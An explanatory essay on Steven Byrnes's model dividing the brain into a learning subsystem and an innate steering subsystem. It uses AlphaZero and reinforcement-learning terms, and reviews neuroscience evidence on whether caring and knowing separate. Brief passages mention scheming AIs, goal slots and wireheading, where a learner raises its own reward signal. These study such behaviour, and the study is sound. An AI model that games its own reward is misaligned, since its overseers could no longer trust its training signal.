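# Learning and steering subsystems in the brain, and whether they separate caring from knowing

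## World models, rewards and goals: the terms of the question

A person can know what somebody else wants and not care whether they get it. A loan shark may understand that a borrower is terrified of losing the house and use that fear to predict the day the money will arrive, yet have no wish to spare the borrower. A grandmother, on the other hand, can care a great deal about her grandson and still buy him the wrong present every year. Since either capacity can be strong while the other is weak, it is natural to ask whether they sit in different parts of the brain.

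Behaviour alone cannot answer that, because one piece of tissue could do both jobs and do one of them badly. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, proposes a model of the brain that suggests an answer. It divides the brain into a large Learning Subsystem, which starts out useless and becomes useful through learning, and a small, mostly innate Steering Subsystem, which runs reflexes and supplies drives and rewards. If the model is right, understanding the borrower's fear belongs to the Learning Subsystem, while whatever makes another person's fear matter traces back, at least in part, to the Steering Subsystem. It is still hard to say whether that gives caring a place of its own, and the same difficulty arises even in a chess program.

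### The terms, in one chess program

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a signal of how well it did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that began with random moves, played against itself, and reached superhuman strength at chess within 24 hours.

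A **reward function** is the rule that turns the present situation into a signal of good or bad from which a system learns. AlphaZero's reward function gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward for intermediate gains such as capturing a queen.

A **world model** is knowledge used to predict the current state of the world, what will happen, and what would happen if one acted. AlphaZero's world model is the rules of chess, which its programmers supplied. The rules determine the next position from the current position and the move, whether the player wants to win or lose. Animals have to learn most of their world model.

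A **policy** links situations to actions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) writes it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move before any search through future moves.

The same network also outputs a single number between −1 and +1. This output is its **value function**, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. If the program goes on to win 60% of its games from some position, draw 30% and lose 10%, the right value for that position is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. People often confuse value with reward, which the reward function gives only at the end of the game. A queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate six moves later brings no reward when it happens, but the value of the position jumps as soon as the sacrifice is sound.

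An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman ties these terms together. In Plaat's notation, slightly shortened, it reads:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy picks in state s, R is the reward function, and P is the world model, which gives the probability that state s′ comes next. A discount γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less; in chess, γ is 1. The value of a position is the reward it brings now plus the average value of the positions that follow. So changing R makes the old values wrong, even if P is still accurate.

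**Planning** means using the world model to compare actions before taking one. AlphaZero plans by tree search. From the current position, it simulates lines of play (800 per move during training), favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability under its policy, or that have led to high values. After the search, it favours the moves it visited most. Reinforcement learning that uses a world model to plan is **model-based**. **Model-free** methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience.

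After each game, training shifts the network's value estimates toward the actual result and its policy toward the moves the search selected. Silver and colleagues repeated this over 44 million games of chess, using a one-line reward function to shape the whole network.

### Goal modules, goal slots and the swap test

A **goal module** is a part of a system that sets what the system pursues and is separate from the part that holds its knowledge. A **goal slot** is the strictest kind of goal module: if its content changes, the system immediately uses the same knowledge to pursue the new goal. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who used it in *Scheming AIs* (2023) for a picture of AI he found in other people's analyses. In that picture, an AI has an engine for achieving goals and a slot that holds the goal, and if the slot is changed, the engine is "immediately and smoothly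 repurposed in pursuit of the new goal".

The **swap test** for whether a part deserves either name is to consider what the system would pursue if that part were replaced and everything else stayed the same.

The clearest example of a goal slot in the full sense is the score in a program that plays noughts and crosses. The game is so small that the program can follow every line of play to its end, score the final positions, and work backward to the best move, without a learned policy or learned values. Reversing the final scores makes the program play to lose from its next move, as well as it previously played to win.

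Chess is too large for that, and the result depends on where one makes the change.

Suppose the programmers reverse the reward during training, so that a loss earns +1 and a win −1, and start again from a random network. The rules and the search procedure stay the same, but nearly everything the network learns is different. A high value now predicts a loss, and the policy favours moves that expose the program's own king and leave the opponent little choice but to attack it. The program becomes expert at a strange variant of chess, in positions that ordinary players rarely see.

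If programmers reverse the reward halfway through training, when the program already plays well, its next move does not change, and it keeps winning for a while. But a win that the network had forecast at +0.9 now returns −1, and each such error shifts the network a little, until after many games the program plays to lose. During training, the reward function therefore qualifies as a goal module, since replacing it eventually changes what the program pursues, but not as a goal slot, because the program has to relearn its values and policy.

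Something close to this happened by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues describe training a language model on a reward learned from human judgments when a change to their code flipped the reward's sign. They wrote that such a flip would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the penalty that kept the model close to natural language. The model therefore produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the original standard. It did not have to relearn English, because it had learned English before training on the reward began. How much knowledge survives a reversal therefore depends a good deal on whether the system learned it by pursuing the old reward or independently.

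If we now leave the finished chess program's network alone and reverse only the scoring rule used by its search, the program picks the moves with the lowest scores for its own side, while still assuming that the opponent plays to win. This time it starts giving away pieces on the next move, because it can use the same estimates of which positions are winning to find the losing ones.

A bot called WorstFish, on the chess site Lichess, is a working example. It runs the strong chess program Stockfish 14 on each legal move for a tenth of a second or less, then plays the worst move. Its page challenges people to lose to it. In one game the bot, playing White, opened with 1. g4 and 2. f3, which allows immediate checkmate. Its opponent passed up that chance but still checkmated the bot later in the game.

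That works like a goal slot against most opponents, but imperfectly. AlphaZero's policy would still give high probability to moves that are good in normal chess, so a reversed search would spend much of its effort on lines it would then reject. The values would also be misleading, because the network learned them from games in which both sides played to win. For example, if both players want to lose and one has a king and queen against a lone king, the reversed value marks the position as a certain failure for the side with the queen, because that side always wins in normal chess. But that player can decline to give mate and take a draw. A program trained from the start to lose would have learned this.

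An even smaller change is to reverse the score of finished games inside the search and leave the network's value estimates as they are. The program then plays normally for most of the game, builds up a winning position, and avoids winning only when checkmate comes within reach of its search. Most of its behaviour stays the same despite the change in its explicit goal, because the learned values still reflect the old one.

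In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, argues that one can easily replace the world model, planner or reward function in a pure planning system, but that a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad under another. Millidge also separates two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that engineers could build a system for any goal. The second, which is the only one that requires a goal slot, is that a system could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs.

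AI researchers care about this because many older arguments about the dangers of AI relied on the idea that a mind is a body of knowledge with an objective attached. If that is right, a very capable AI could have almost any objective, and its competence would reveal little about which. Critics reply that trained networks are not built this way. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), hold that such a network learns many habits tied to particular contexts, and that its "goal" is a description people add afterwards. The evidence is not yet settled. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a representation of the next step of a task inside a language model that writes code. When they moved it into a program in another language, it usually triggered the same step there. That is a portable goal on a very small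 scale, and the prompt had spelled out the steps beforehand. The brain is relevant because it is an existing system that may have separate parts for knowledge and for goals. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, call the Steering Subsystem the organism's reward function and liken it to the +1 and −1 of AlphaZero. The comparison is a good one but, as with AlphaZero, a separate reward function during learning does not guarantee that the system will have a separate part for its goal afterwards.

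### The parts of the brain

The **cortex** is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it handles most of what people call thinking, including perception, language and planning. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who has written on both brains and AI, describes it in the magazine Asterisk as a learning machine with a fairly uniform structure, which could equally well learn to drive a car or to produce language. The **insula** is a region of cortex hidden beneath the folds at the side of the brain. It receives signals about the state of the body, such as pain, nausea and heartbeat, and researchers often connect it with feelings, so it is hard to place on one side of a division between knowing and caring.

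The **striatum** lies beneath the cortex. It takes input from almost the whole cortex and helps to select actions based on how rewarding they were in the past. The **amygdala**, an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, is best known for its role in learning what to fear.

The **hypothalamus** is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and reproduction. The **brainstem** joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, swallowing and many other reflexes. Chen and Macosko point out that even swallowing, which animals do not learn, requires dozens of muscles to act in a precise sequence to keep food out of the airway. The brainstem also processes some sensory information itself. Marblestone writes that one part of it, the superior colliculus, detects movement, faces and threats before the visual cortex has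 finished processing the scene.

**Dopamine** is a chemical messenger. Cells in the upper brainstem send it to the striatum and to parts of the cortex. It has a popular reputation as the brain's pleasure signal, but the activity of some dopamine cells fits better with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the reward-prediction error. A model-free system can improve its value estimates after every step with this rule:

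V(s) ← V(s) + α [R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus what the system had forecast. It is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they go as expected, so a fully expected reward produces no error, however pleasant it is. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate.

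In these terms, the loan shark's world model contains the borrower's fear, but the value function gives that fear no weight. The cortex is the obvious candidate for the world model, but the missing weight is harder to trace to one part of the brain. The striatum helps to learn estimates of value, but those estimates depend on rewards that, on Byrnes's account, originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A person might fail to care because they never had the innate reward, or because learning never connected it to people like the borrower.

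## What the two subsystems are

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain by whether each part is useful before the animal has learned anything. A part is **learning from scratch** if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. These parts belong to the Learning Subsystem, and the parts that have to work from the start belong to the Steering Subsystem.

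A blank flash drive learns from scratch in this sense, because it holds nothing useful until somebody stores data on it. So does a neural network with random weights, such as AlphaZero before its first game. The easiest example in the brain is the hippocampus, which stores memories of events and is little use to an animal that has not experienced anything yet. Byrnes claims that the whole of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learns from scratch too. He often says "at birth" as shorthand, but a fetus can already learn from sounds and from its own movements, so a newborn's cortex may already have learned a little.

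### What each one contains

Byrnes puts the entire cortex in the Learning Subsystem, counting the hippocampus and part of the amygdala as cortex. He also includes the striatum, defined broadly to cover the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and another part of the amygdala. Together, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, makes up about another 10%.

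The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, plus some small structures such as the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum and receives much of its output. The thalamus does not fit neatly into either subsystem, because it works largely as part of the cortex's learning machinery but also has other functions.

Byrnes originally estimated that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, including all of the pallidum and the thalamus. In July 2024 he removed those two and lowered the figure to "more than 90%". Chen and Macosko go further and assign the whole pallidum to the Steering Subsystem. The amygdala and the lower part of the striatum are harder to place, and their placement matters more because both are heavily involved in what an animal wants.

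A brain region's volume is a poor guide to its importance. The cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, yet some people without one live independently and have jobs. Byrnes does infer from size that flexible intelligence needs a very large Learning Subsystem. His evidence is that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. The inference seems reasonable, but these figures are not evidence that the telencephalon learns from scratch, since a cortex full of innate knowledge could have grown in the same way.

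### What learning from scratch does not mean

On Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch still has a great deal of inborn structure, so the idea differs from the **blank slate**, which holds that the mind has none. The genes set the rules by which the cortex's connections change, the rules that turn stored information into output, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. He writes that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, although he thinks the real cortex runs something close to a single algorithm.

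The definition allows any amount of innate design, as long as the system's output is useless until it has trained. For example, engineers often wire image-recognition networks to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. This builds in a fact about images, but the network still produces useless output before training.

Learning from scratch is also compatible with nature mattering more than nurture. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, a bird's brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The young bird makes noises, the brainstem scores them, and a learning algorithm gradually finds the movements that score well. The bird has learned to sing from scratch, but its genes determined the song, so most people would rightly call the song innate.

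Byrnes made that bird up to keep the point simple. Real songbirds are more complicated, as Marblestone describes in Asterisk. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. As it practises, some of its dopamine cells respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. The bird's tendency to copy is innate, but it has to learn the standard by which it judges its own singing.

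A third confusion is with **plasticity**, which covers any lasting change in the brain. The Steering Subsystem also has plasticity. Mice have a hypothalamic circuit that makes them more aggressive the more fights they have won, and rats have one that raises their appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Byrnes compares these to single variables in a computer program, like a video game's record of how much health a player has left. Genes determine what the variable means and what it does, and experience changes only its value. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may have millions or billions of adjustable weights, none of which means anything in particular until training gives it a role.

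Byrnes suggests asking whether a mechanism would work better if it were bigger. A larger neural network can usually learn more, but it is unclear what a larger tally of fights would be. The superior colliculus, the visual centre in the brainstem, is a case in between. It keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and it can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight numbers, enough to shift and stretch two of the maps in both directions until they match the third. A harder case is taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill after eating something new avoids that taste from then on. A store of bad tastes looks more like real learning than like a single variable, and Byrnes has named it as a possible exception, though he does not know which part of the brain holds it.

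### Innate circuits as "business logic"

Programmers use the term **business logic** for code that carries out the particular rules of some real-world activity. In *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series, Byrnes gives a made-up example from tax software. The program attaches two extra forms if a company files in California or Texas, and another if the ledger is 500,000 or more. Nobody could work these rules out from general principles, so a programmer has to write them down one by one.

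Byrnes thinks the genome has to contain rules for running an animal, such as "to vomit, contract these muscles and release those hormones," "when cold, get goosebumps," and "if the view suggests the edge of a cliff, treat the situation as bad." Chen and Macosko adopt the analogy to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem contain so many specialized cell types, since each rule needs its own inputs, outputs and timing.

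When an animal is undernourished, one such rule in its Steering Subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. Only one of these effects is a reward, so the comparison with AlphaZero's +1 and −1 is incomplete. AlphaZero's reward function just scores games, while the Steering Subsystem also acts directly on the body, with or without help from the cortex.

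The Steering Subsystem is named mainly for the rewards it sends to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to manage their reputations. Byrnes's explanation, which he admits is oversimplified, is that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status. The Steering Subsystem also sends error signals that train particular regions, and chemical signals that change settings such as the learning rate. The Learning Subsystem sends the Steering Subsystem commands for action and learned predictions about where the current thought is leading. Byrnes calls the circuits that make these predictions **Thought Assessors**. The Steering Subsystem uses the predictions, along with its own sensory input, to work out the next reward.

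### Why the genes cannot point to a learned concept

The tax program can check for California because its programmer knows where each file stores the state's name. The genome doesn't contain the location of anything the cortex learns, and Byrnes's main argument for two separate subsystems depends on this.

A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. The visual cortex may well develop neurons that respond to the same shapes, but which neurons do so depends on their random starting connections and on what that particular mouse happens to see. Genes build the brain before any of this happens, so they cannot specify a connection between the right cortical neurons and the running circuit. The detector therefore has to be a circuit whose wiring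 the genes do control.

Each subsystem therefore generally needs its own way of processing the senses, and the brain does seem to have one for each. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. Taste signals go to both a region of cortex and a cluster of cells in the lower brainstem. Smell is similar, including in fruit flies, where odour signals go both to a learning centre called the mushroom body and to the lateral horn, a separate region that handles innate responses.

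Byrnes disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes argues that neither system could do the other's work. No animal could have evolved an innate detector for the smell of one particular tree near its nest, and a mouse that had to learn about hawks by trial and error would probably be killed the first time it met one.

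This is a good argument, but it assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, so it can't also prove that. If the genes could build hawk-detecting neurons at a fixed place in the visual cortex, they could also connect them to the circuit for running away. The duplicate senses fit Byrnes's model, but they might exist only for speed, since the superior colliculus is faster than the cortex. The genes do control the large-scale wiring of the cortex, so they can specify a rough location, such as a whole visual area. That would be useless for picking out hawks but might be enough for a cruder reaction.

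The argument also rules out only a connection that exists before learning. Suppose the superior colliculus makes a mouse run every time a hawk appears. A simple learning rule could then strengthen the links from whichever cortical neurons were active just beforehand, until those neurons could trigger the running themselves. Byrnes's Thought Assessors work roughly like this, and he uses them to explain how people come to have strong feelings about things like debt, which no innate detector recognizes. So learned concepts can eventually trigger innate reactions, provided that some innate detector first supplies the training signal.

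The mouse's Steering Subsystem contains some knowledge of what a hawk looks like from below. The two subsystems separate what an animal learns from what it inherits, which is close to the division between knowing and caring but not identical to it.

### Why a learner should not adjust its own reward

Byrnes has a second reason for keeping the parts separate. Imagine a brain that calculates reward as

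reward = b + how well fed the animal is

and that has one learning rule, which adjusts every number in the brain in whatever direction increases the reward. Finding food raises the reward a little, after a lot of effort. Increasing b raises it immediately and in every situation. The rule would therefore push b up without limit, and the animal would starve to death with an enormous reward. AI researchers call this kind of short circuit **wireheading**. Byrnes points out that humans do it to some extent, but that any theory of the brain has to explain why we do not all do it permanently within five minutes of birth. His explanation is that the part that looks for good plans and the part that judges them learn from different signals by different rules.

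That much seems right, but it does not establish that there are two subsystems. The argument requires a separate learning rule, and two rules can operate in the same tissue. AlphaZero's policy and value function share a network, yet the values do not drift up to +1, because the results of real games correct them. In Byrnes's own model, the cortex comes up with plans and the Thought Assessors help to judge them, and both belong to the Learning Subsystem. So the argument first separates planning from judging within the Learning Subsystem. To extend the separation to the hypothalamus, it must add that the Thought Assessors need something to learn from that the planner cannot alter.

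The standard does not have to be innate. A songbird learns its tutor's song, and its memory of that song can serve as the standard as long as practising does not change it. Even a fixed reward function offers limited protection, because an animal that cannot change the function can still manipulate its inputs. Chen and Macosko give the example of refined sugar, which satisfies a drive that evolved to make people seek nutritious food.

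### Where the model came from

Byrnes credits the writings of Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist, with pushing him toward the two-part picture. Hawkins divides the brain into an "old brain" that supplies drives and a "new brain", the neocortex. Byrnes quotes his line that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes keeps the division but drops the labels, which recall Paul MacLean's discredited theory of a reptilian brain under a mammalian one. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems. He also thinks Hawkins is inconsistent, because Hawkins elsewhere describes the neocortex as longing for a better future that the old brain might ruin. If the neocortex has no goals of its own, that longing must also come from outside it.

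A similar idea came from machine learning. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain optimizes many cost functions, which are measures of error that learning tends to reduce, and that these vary between regions and over development. For example, an area that comes to recognize faces might begin by training on a crude cue such as two dots above a line. They also suggested that evolution had separated the cost functions from the machinery that optimizes them, and their reason does not depend on genetic addresses or wireheading. If the whole cortex shares one optimization algorithm, improving it helps every region, while changing one region's cost function can improve that region without affecting the others, so evolution could make progress faster.

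Unlike Byrnes later, Marblestone and colleagues left open where the separation lies and whether the brain has one at all. They thought that some circuits in the cortex might compute cost functions for other parts of the cortex, or that different parts of a single neuron might do the two jobs. They also distinguished reward from the error signals that train a particular region, and said little about reward because other researchers had studied it extensively.

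Byrnes first published his series in early 2022 and has revised it several times since. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the 2026 revision, he writes that the reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that all human desires come from it directly or indirectly, including the desires for compassion and justice. He adds that programmers who build an AI on the same principles will find a "reward function slot" in their source code. Changing what is in this slot changes what the system learns to want but need not change what it wants now, so it is not a goal slot in Carlsmith's sense.

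Marblestone took up the model in his Asterisk essay, which recalls his 2016 proposal and credits Byrnes with recasting the entire brain as two interacting systems. In February 2026, Chen and Macosko applied it to the study of cell types. They name Byrnes as "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and thank him for help during the writing and Marblestone for conversations. These three accounts agree closely, but they should not be treated as independent, because the people who wrote them have been talking to one another. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, provides better outside support. It divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along a similar boundary. Byrnes considers it the closest match in the literature and regrets that it received so little attention.

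Byrnes finds it surprisingly hard to tell what other neuroscientists think, because most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has said that the cortex does. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, to reject the idea, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained, which would make it useful from the start.

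## Evidence that the cortex learns from scratch and the brainstem does not

Nobody has found a direct test of whether the cortex starts out useless, because it begins learning while it is still growing. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence from cell types, newborn behaviour, circuit layout, and animals with unusual early lives.

### Cell types

In December 2023, two teams published atlases of the entire mouse brain. Each team measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and used software to group similar cells into clusters, which serve as a working definition of cell types. For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) collected about 7 million cells from 317 mice, discarded the poor-quality ones, and sorted the remaining 4 million into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 are neuronal. The table groups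 neurons as the atlas does, by location and by whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

| Neurons in the atlas by Yao and colleagues | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex, including hippocampus: excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum, pallidum and neighbouring areas: inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus, with parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and habenula: excitatory | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, serotonin and dopamine | 1,431 |
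| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory | 1,040 |

Some clusters appear in both the second and third rows, so the column adds up to more than the real total. Even so, the last two rows contain 2,471 clusters, almost half of all the neuronal ones. Uneven sampling does not explain this, because the cortex has 4 to 15 times the volume of each other major structure and supplied far more cells. If anything, the atlas undercounts the brainstem, because large neurons there are easily damaged when researchers break the tissue into single cells.

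In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), the other team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters. They also counted how many cell types were needed to account for 95% of the cells they could place in each small structure. By that measure, the midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla.

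The human brain shows a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes an atlas that sorts more than three million cell nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. One very mixed group has less than a tenth of the cells but over a third of the subclusters. It includes more than half of the neurons from the hypothalamus and many from the brainstem. Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the atlas, told Axios (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023) that the team was "a bit surprised" to find so many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex.

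Chen and Macosko, who were both on the team behind the second mouse atlas, explain the difference with a power law:

T = c × N^β

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types, and c is a constant. They propose that β is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. For example, doubling the number of neurons would increase the number of cell types by about 15% if β is 0.2 and by about 130% if β is 1.2. In their view, a learning region grows like an artificial neural network, by adding more copies of the same parts, while each new reflex or drive needs its own parts.

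The power law's exponent, β, mostly reflects how many cell types neighbouring areas share. Two areas of cortex share most of their types, so counting them together doubles N and hardly changes T. Two brainstem nuclei (small clumps of neurons) tend to have different types, so counting them together doubles both N and T, which already gives a β of about 1. Yao and colleagues actually found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many nuclei of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

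The two teams also describe the deep regions differently. Chen and Macosko call the cell types there highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that these types closely resemble one another, while the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer types that differ more from one another. A stricter standard for a separate type would therefore remove more types from the brainstem than from the cortex. The choice of standard can greatly change the count. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* traces the count for one family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex, which began at three types and then doubled or tripled from one study to the next.

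Neither atlas relies on Byrnes's model, so the counts are independent evidence. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent, because they fitted Byrnes's two-part division to the counts. Yao and colleagues have a similar explanation of their own, that the lower part of the brain handles survival and the upper part handles adaptation. But they think the survival cell types have changed little in evolution, while Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new ones.

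More importantly, we can't tell what a region computes from how many cell types it has. Genes can build precise wiring with few cell types, for example by laying down chemical gradients that guide fibres from the eye to the right places in the superior colliculus. Both atlases also describe adult mice, and Langlieb and colleagues say it will take more data to learn which clusters are fixed in development and which change with experience. The atlases are good evidence that the genome puts a lot of detail into the hypothalamus and brainstem, but much weaker evidence that the cortex starts out useless.

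### Newborn behaviour

If Byrnes is right, anything useful a newborn does, such as grimacing at a bitter taste, must come from the Steering Subsystem unless the cortex learned it in the womb. Babies in their first hours turn their eyes and head further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a scrambled one, and this tendency fades in the second month. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed a similar explanation, in which an innate mechanism below the cortex directs the baby's gaze to faces and the cortex learns about faces from what the baby then sees.

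The theory fits the two-part model very well, but nobody had observed the mechanism in a baby's brain. *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns* (Buiatti et al., 2019) reports recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of babies a few days old. The recordings showed responses in the cortex that were specific to upright, face-like patterns. The cortex could be receiving this signal from regions below it, or it could have learned the response in a few days. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that a newborn's cortex has no part in the behaviour.

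The evidence on movement is stronger. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They think researchers in many infant studies mistake the work of the brainstem for that of the cortex. For example, when a baby looks longer at one display than another, a psychologist may interpret a brainstem reflex as evidence of thought.

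But a late start does not prove learning, since teeth also appear months after birth without any learning. The motor cortex might start late because its long fibres need time to reach the spinal cord and mature. A region that does not control the muscles could also be doing useful processing that does not show in the baby's behaviour. Newborns therefore provide good evidence that the brainstem works early, but only indirect evidence about why the cortex works late.

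### Similar circuits and random mixing

The adult cortex handles vision, movement, language and planning with circuits that look much alike. Byrnes thinks this is hard to explain unless the cortex learns from scratch. A single learning algorithm can produce text, images or music depending on its training data, so one algorithm in the cortex could produce different skills from different inputs. If each area instead came with its own innate program, the areas would probably look more different.

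Areas of the cortex do differ somewhat. Most have six layers, but some have three, and layer thickness and neuron shape also vary. The human primary visual cortex has several cell types that other areas lack, and more than twice their ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind, whereas there is no useful halfway point between two unrelated algorithms.

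That is a reasonable argument for a shared algorithm, but two otherwise identical patches of cortex could in principle begin with different connection strengths, just as two identical memory chips can contain different programs. Uniformity counts against this mainly because it is hard to see how the genes would specify so many different sets of connection strengths in such similar tissue. The argument from uniformity is even weaker for the striatum, where Byrnes relies on a common embryonic origin and on one kind of cell, the medium spiny neuron, that appears throughout it.

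Byrnes puts more weight on **pattern separation**, in which many small neurons, often granule cells, each combine a few incoming signals at random. In his example, a company wants to predict sales at possible restaurant sites from figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices. With 100 figures, there are 161,700 ways to combine three of them. Most are useless, but a few happen to track sales well, and the next layer can learn to rely on those. Byrnes thinks brains use this method because neurons can easily adjust one layer of connections to reduce an error, but have trouble passing the error back through several layers.

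If the mixing is random, the genes do not determine which granule cell will carry which combination. They therefore cannot set the next layer's connections to useful values in advance, and that layer has to learn from scratch, even if the animal would benefit from a head start.

The best example of random wiring is in flies. *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Caron, Ruta and colleagues, 2013) traced the inputs of 200 neurons in the fly's centre for learning about smells and found that knowing some of a neuron's inputs did not help predict the others. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used a more complete wiring map and found that some inputs reach the same neuron more often than expected by chance. This fits Byrnes's argument, which needs randomness only on a small scale.

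The cerebellum, which is full of granule cells, is a plausible second case. The cortex is a more doubtful one. A neuroscientist who debated Byrnes in the comments on his post accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly, but doubted that connections within the cortex are random in this way and noted that the idea does not fit the motor cortex.

The argument also suggests a possible exception in the brainstem, the dorsal cochlear nucleus. This early stage of hearing has granule cells and a circuit much like the cerebellum's, and Langlieb and colleagues found close relatives of the cerebellum's local neurons there. *A cerebellum-like circuit in the auditory system cancels responses to self-generated sounds* (Singla and colleagues, 2017) reports that this circuit in mice cancels responses to the sound of the animal's own licking. If the circuit learns to do that from scratch, part of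 the brainstem belongs with the Learning Subsystem, though it is a small part with no obvious role in drives.

### Deprivation and rewiring

Experimenters can also change what the cortex receives. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, raised three monkeys without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welding masks. Monkeys normally develop patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Brain scans of these three showed patches for other categories, such as hands, but none for faces. Their maps of the visual field were normal.

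So whether the cortex develops a working face area depends on what the animal sees. But Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge that experience might be necessary either to form the patches or to maintain them, so an innate face area might have disappeared from lack of use. The normal maps of the visual field also indicate that much of the organization did not depend on the missing experience.

The study also challenges the claim about the brainstem. Normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, but the deprived monkeys did not, and Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. But Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, had found that infant monkeys who had never seen a face still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. An innate preference may exist at first and fade without use, as the newborn's does. The monkey evidence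 for an innate face detector below the cortex is mixed.

Experiments on rewired ferrets provide striking evidence that inputs shape the cortex. Surgeons removed the usual inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eye grew in, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells with similar preferences sat near one another, although their arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

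In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets perceive visual signals sent to the auditory cortex as light or sound. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and taught the animals, through the normal side, to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently saw with their auditory cortex, though less sharply than normal.

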